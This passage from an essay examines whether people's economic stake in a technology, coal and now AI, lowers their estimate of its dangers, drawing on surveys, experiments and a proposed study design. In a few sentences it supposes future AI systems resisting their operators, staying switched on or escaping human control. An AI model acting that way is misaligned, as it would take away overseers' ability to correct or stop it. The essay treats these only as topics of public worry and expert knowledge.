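Tvinnereim and Ivarsflaten (2016), in *Fossil fuels, employment, and support for climate policies*, used a large Norwegian online survey to compare fossil fuel workers with everyone else. The fossil fuel workers were less likely to support climate policies that would be especially costly to their industry, but just as likely to support policies that would cost it less. In *Climate policy*, a University of Bergen summary, Ivarsflaten gives geothermal energy as an example, since it would offer oil workers related jobs.

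This looks more like an open trade-off than a denial of the danger. Someone who thought climate change was a hoax would have less reason to support any climate policy, although they might still support geothermal drilling because it creates jobs.

But people who oppose a policy can also doubt the danger. Tvinnereim's earlier working paper, *Fossil Fuel Employment and Public Opinion about Climate Change* (2014), found that Norwegians who worked with fossil fuels accepted mainstream climate science significantly less than the general population. Their jobs may have changed their minds, or people who already doubted the science may have been more willing to take a job in oil.

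### American coal counties

Campa and Szucs (2026), in *Facing the Hard Truth*, largely avoided this problem by studying places that lost much of the industry they depended on. Of the 84 American counties that had more than 300 coal mining jobs in 2012, 48 had lost at least half of those jobs by 2020. In 2012, 49% of the people surveyed in those 48 counties believed in climate change, compared with 52% in the others. By 2022, the share had grown by 10 percentage points more in the 48 counties than in the others. Falling gas prices and other pressures on the mines, rather than residents' opinions, determined which counties lost jobs, and Campa and Szucs found no sign that different people had moved in.

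Layoffs also make people poorer, which might itself have changed their views. Campa and Szucs made the same comparison for counties that lost manufacturing jobs and found that the effect was specific to coal. The effect stayed the same after they accounted for changes in local newspapers, and views on gun control and abortion did not shift with it. Campa and Szucs conclude that people who depend on coal find it hard both to accept that it does serious harm and to think well of themselves.

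Miners made up only about 1.2% of the population in these counties, so even if every miner had changed his mind, that would have added only a point or two. Most of the 10 points must have come from relatives, shopkeepers and neighbours. This fits Bénabou's idea that people ignore a danger more readily when their fate depends on others who are ignoring it too. The estimate is imprecise, though, because the 2012 survey had only 293 usable respondents in the layoff counties, and 10 points is about 29 of them.

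The survey question also mixes belief with support for action. Campa and Szucs counted people as believers if they chose a statement that "some action should be taken" or that immediate action was necessary. A miner who accepted the science but wanted to keep his job might have chosen the statement calling for more research before any action. Once the mine closed, he could support action without risking his job. He would then count as a new believer, although his estimate of the danger hadn't changed.

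The study also can't show how dependence would affect people's worry without an industry campaign, because the whole country had heard the same claims from oil and coal companies for decades. It is better evidence that dependence affects who accepts such claims.

### Hard times

A general fear of losing one's income might also lower concern about distant dangers. To test this during the recession that began at the end of 2007, the economists Matthew Kahn and Matt Kotchen built a database of weekly Google searches in each state from January 2004 to February 2010, according to InvestSMART's *Caring less about climate change*. Searches for "global warming" fell most in the states where unemployment had risen most, according to Kahn's *Flashing Back to the Day When Rush Limbaugh Discussed my Environmental Research* (2013). Searches for "unemployment" rose most in the same states.

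Someone who stops searching for "global warming" may still believe in it and be busy looking for work. The surveys in Kahn and Kotchen's *Environmental Concern and the Business Cycle* are more relevant because they asked people what they believed. When a state's unemployment rate rose, its residents became less likely to think that global warming was happening. People don't learn anything about the climate by losing a job, so this change in belief would be hard to defend as a response to evidence.

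Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz, who study public opinion on climate change, dispute the finding. They followed the same Americans over time and found little evidence that those whose finances or local economies had worsened became less likely to believe in climate change. They thought changing signals from politicians were a better explanation.

The coal study gives them some support. Belief rose faster in the coal counties that lost jobs than it did elsewhere, though it should have fallen there if hard times lowered belief. So a stake in a particular technology seems to matter more than general worry about money. If the same is true of AI, a crash that ended people's reliance on it might make them more willing to see its dangers, even though it also made them poorer.

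### People who use AI

Many people who use AI also distrust it. By August 2025, 55% of Americans used generative AI, and in the November 2026 exit poll two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. If voters use AI at the same rate as other Americans, at least 22% of voters both use it and expect more harm than good, which is about two-fifths of the voters who use it. They may have been thinking of jobs or privacy, though, rather than a catastrophe.

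Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, followed 114 American adults for 14 months. The participants rated their own dependence on AI, including over-reliance and losing control of how much they used it, and answered questions about their positive and negative attitudes to AI in general.

| Average score | June 2024 | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on AI (from 5 to 20) | 6.01 | 6.33 | 6.87 |
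| Positive attitudes (from 1 to 5) | 3.84 | 3.90 | 3.65 |
| Negative attitudes (from 1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.17 |

Dependence rose and negative attitudes fell. A study that measures 114 people more than once can reliably detect an average change of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Positive attitudes fell by 0.38 standard deviations and negative ones by 0.50, so both changes are probably real for this group. It is less clear whether they apply to other people, since 35 of the 149 participants did not return, and those who left were younger and more likely to have reported a mental health condition.

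The results are weak evidence that dependence makes people calmer. Dependence rose for 41% of the participants and negative attitudes for 23%, so many people grew no more negative about AI even though they hadn't become more dependent on it. Positive attitudes also fell, which looks more like the novelty wearing off, since people who were persuading themselves that AI was safe would presumably have kept their good opinion of it. Even at the end, average dependence was near the bottom of the scale, and it reflected habit and feeling rather than needing AI to do a job. Suh and colleagues also didn't ask about a catastrophe.

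The study grew out of an experiment in the summer of 2024, in which researchers asked 89 people to talk to an AI system for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, mostly about personal matters, while another 60 carried on as usual. A year later, the 69 people remaining in the first group had an average negative score of 3.21, and the 45 remaining in the second had 3.11. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. But groups of this size can reliably show only gaps of at least about half a standard deviation, so the five weeks may have had a smaller effect in either direction. The second group was also free to use AI.

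### Three explanations for calm users

Suppose a survey found that people who use AI every day think a catastrophe is less likely than people who never use it do. Dependence might have lowered the users' estimates, but it is also possible that people who were already less worried were more willing to use AI, or that users learned something from experience that justified a lower estimate.

People's choice of whether to use a technology can by itself produce a large gap in worry between users and non-users, just as a team's average estimate of a risk falls when its most worried members resign. Experience, by contrast, is a good reason to change one's mind about some dangers. A clerk who has used a chatbot for two years knows how often it makes mistakes but has learned much less about whether a future system would resist its operators. A few years without a disaster are also only weak evidence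 that none will come. So if daily users thought catastrophe far less likely than other people did, their experience probably wouldn't justify the whole gap.

Using a technology might also make people worry less by building trust. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had 1,256 people ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. They randomly varied whether it had a human photo or a picture of a computer, a human name or a code, and a friendly or a machine-like style. People who found the chatbot more human had more confidence in its competence, and those with more confidence thought the investment less risky. Among people who knew little about finance, each extra point of perceived human-likeness on a seven-point scale was associated, through this confidence, with a risk rating about 0.09 points lower.

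That is a small effect on a seven-point risk scale, and the experiment doesn't show that human-like design caused it. The most human design made the chatbot seem somewhat more human, but trust did not differ significantly between designs. Trusting people may be quicker to see a chatbot as human. Overall, people who found it more human rated the investment slightly riskier. The question was also about losing money on one investment, and a person can trust a chatbot's financial advice and still fear what more capable systems might do.

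### An experiment that would separate them

Researchers could separate the three explanations in two steps. First, they would find people who don't use AI and give a random half of them AI tools for their work for a year. Choosing at random would keep calmer people from selecting themselves into the group that uses AI. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a similar method, in which researchers working with OpenAI randomly assigned people to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations with an AI system every day for a month, to see how their preferences changed. The same approach could measure changes in people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

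In the second step, the researchers would promise a random half of the users an equally good replacement if regulators ever switched the AI off. Only the other half would then have much to lose from a shutdown, though all the users would have had the same experience with the AI and the same evidence about its risks.

| If this is the explanation | People given AI, compared with people without it | Users with no replacement, compared with users who have one |
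|---|---|---|
| Calm people choose to use AI | Same estimate | Same estimate |
| Experience informs people | Higher or lower estimate, depending on what they learned | Same estimate |
| Dependence lowers the estimate | Lower estimate | Lower estimate |

To reliably detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, the experiment would need about 1,570 people in each group, nearly 14 times as many as Suh and colleagues had in total. It would also have to measure worry about catastrophe separately from worry about jobs and privacy, because a year of using AI at work might make people more worried about their jobs and less worried about extinction.

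Researchers could also look for the AI equivalent of a coal layoff by surveying staff before and after their firm stops using AI. But miners learned nothing about the climate from the decline of coal, whereas firms such as Microsoft and Walmart have cut back on AI partly because of errors and security lapses. Their staff therefore had new evidence about AI and also relied on it less.

### When lack of knowledge looks like a motive

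People may also be calm about a danger because they have never heard the argument that it exists. Field asked his 111 AI experts how well they knew several ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew it better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in their answers.

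The gap was wider on whether people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. Among experts who knew about scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that they can, compared with 41% of the others. An engineer in the second group who works for an AI company and agrees might seem to be protecting his salary when he has just never read about the problem.

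These figures don't prove that knowledge makes people worry. Only about 25 of the experts knew scalable oversight well, so 15% of them is about four people. The sample also included about ten safety researchers, who know these terms and are worried, and they alone could have produced much of the pattern. Worried people also have more reason to read about safety.

Field tested this more directly by randomly giving each participant one of four short texts. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news article that didn't mention extinction. The participants' views hardly changed. If ignorance were the main reason for their calm, a good explanation should have changed their views more. But the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people continued past it, or about 22 for each text.

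A motive can also keep people ignorant. An engineer with a large stake in AI may never choose to read a paper about losing control of it, and would then be as uninformed as a colleague who never had the chance. Researchers could tell them apart by offering both a free summary of the evidence and seeing who opens it.

### People whom AI threatens

People who would gain from an AI slowdown have a motive to overrate the danger, as Kumar, Themelis and colleagues argued in a 2026 essay from a research group at Boston University. They think that the heads of AI companies have come to believe their own hype, but that writers, artists and academics are open to the same kind of error. On their account, these groups accept weak arguments against AI because it threatens their income and status. Colleagues who are not under threat then join in, partly because attacking AI shows that they are on the right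 side.

Their examples are the claims that chatbots are too unreliable for serious work, that using them greatly damages the environment, and that their makers stole the work they trained them on. They estimate that a year of heavy chatbot use produces about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, while the average American is responsible for about 14 tonnes a year. They take the future growth of data centres more seriously. They also accept that a critic's argument can be right whatever the motive behind it, and that a teacher or an artist may understand the damage to their own field better than anyone else.

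The essay presents an argument but no measurements, and none of its three main examples concerns a catastrophe. Kumar and colleagues list mass death and human extinction among the worries that deserve more attention. The first claim could lower a critic's estimate of the risk of catastrophe, because someone who thinks that a chatbot only strings words together has a reason to doubt that its successors could escape human control. A writer who feels threatened might therefore exaggerate AI's effects on culture and still dismiss the idea that it could kill people.

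The test for motive also works for people who lose work to AI. A translator who is losing clients to AI would benefit from a slowdown, so her stake in continued AI development (*S*) is negative. If motive affects her estimate of the danger, that estimate should rise as she loses more clients. Researchers could ask translators for their estimates shortly before and after they lose a major client. But losing the client would also show a translator how capable AI has become, which is a fair reason to worry more.
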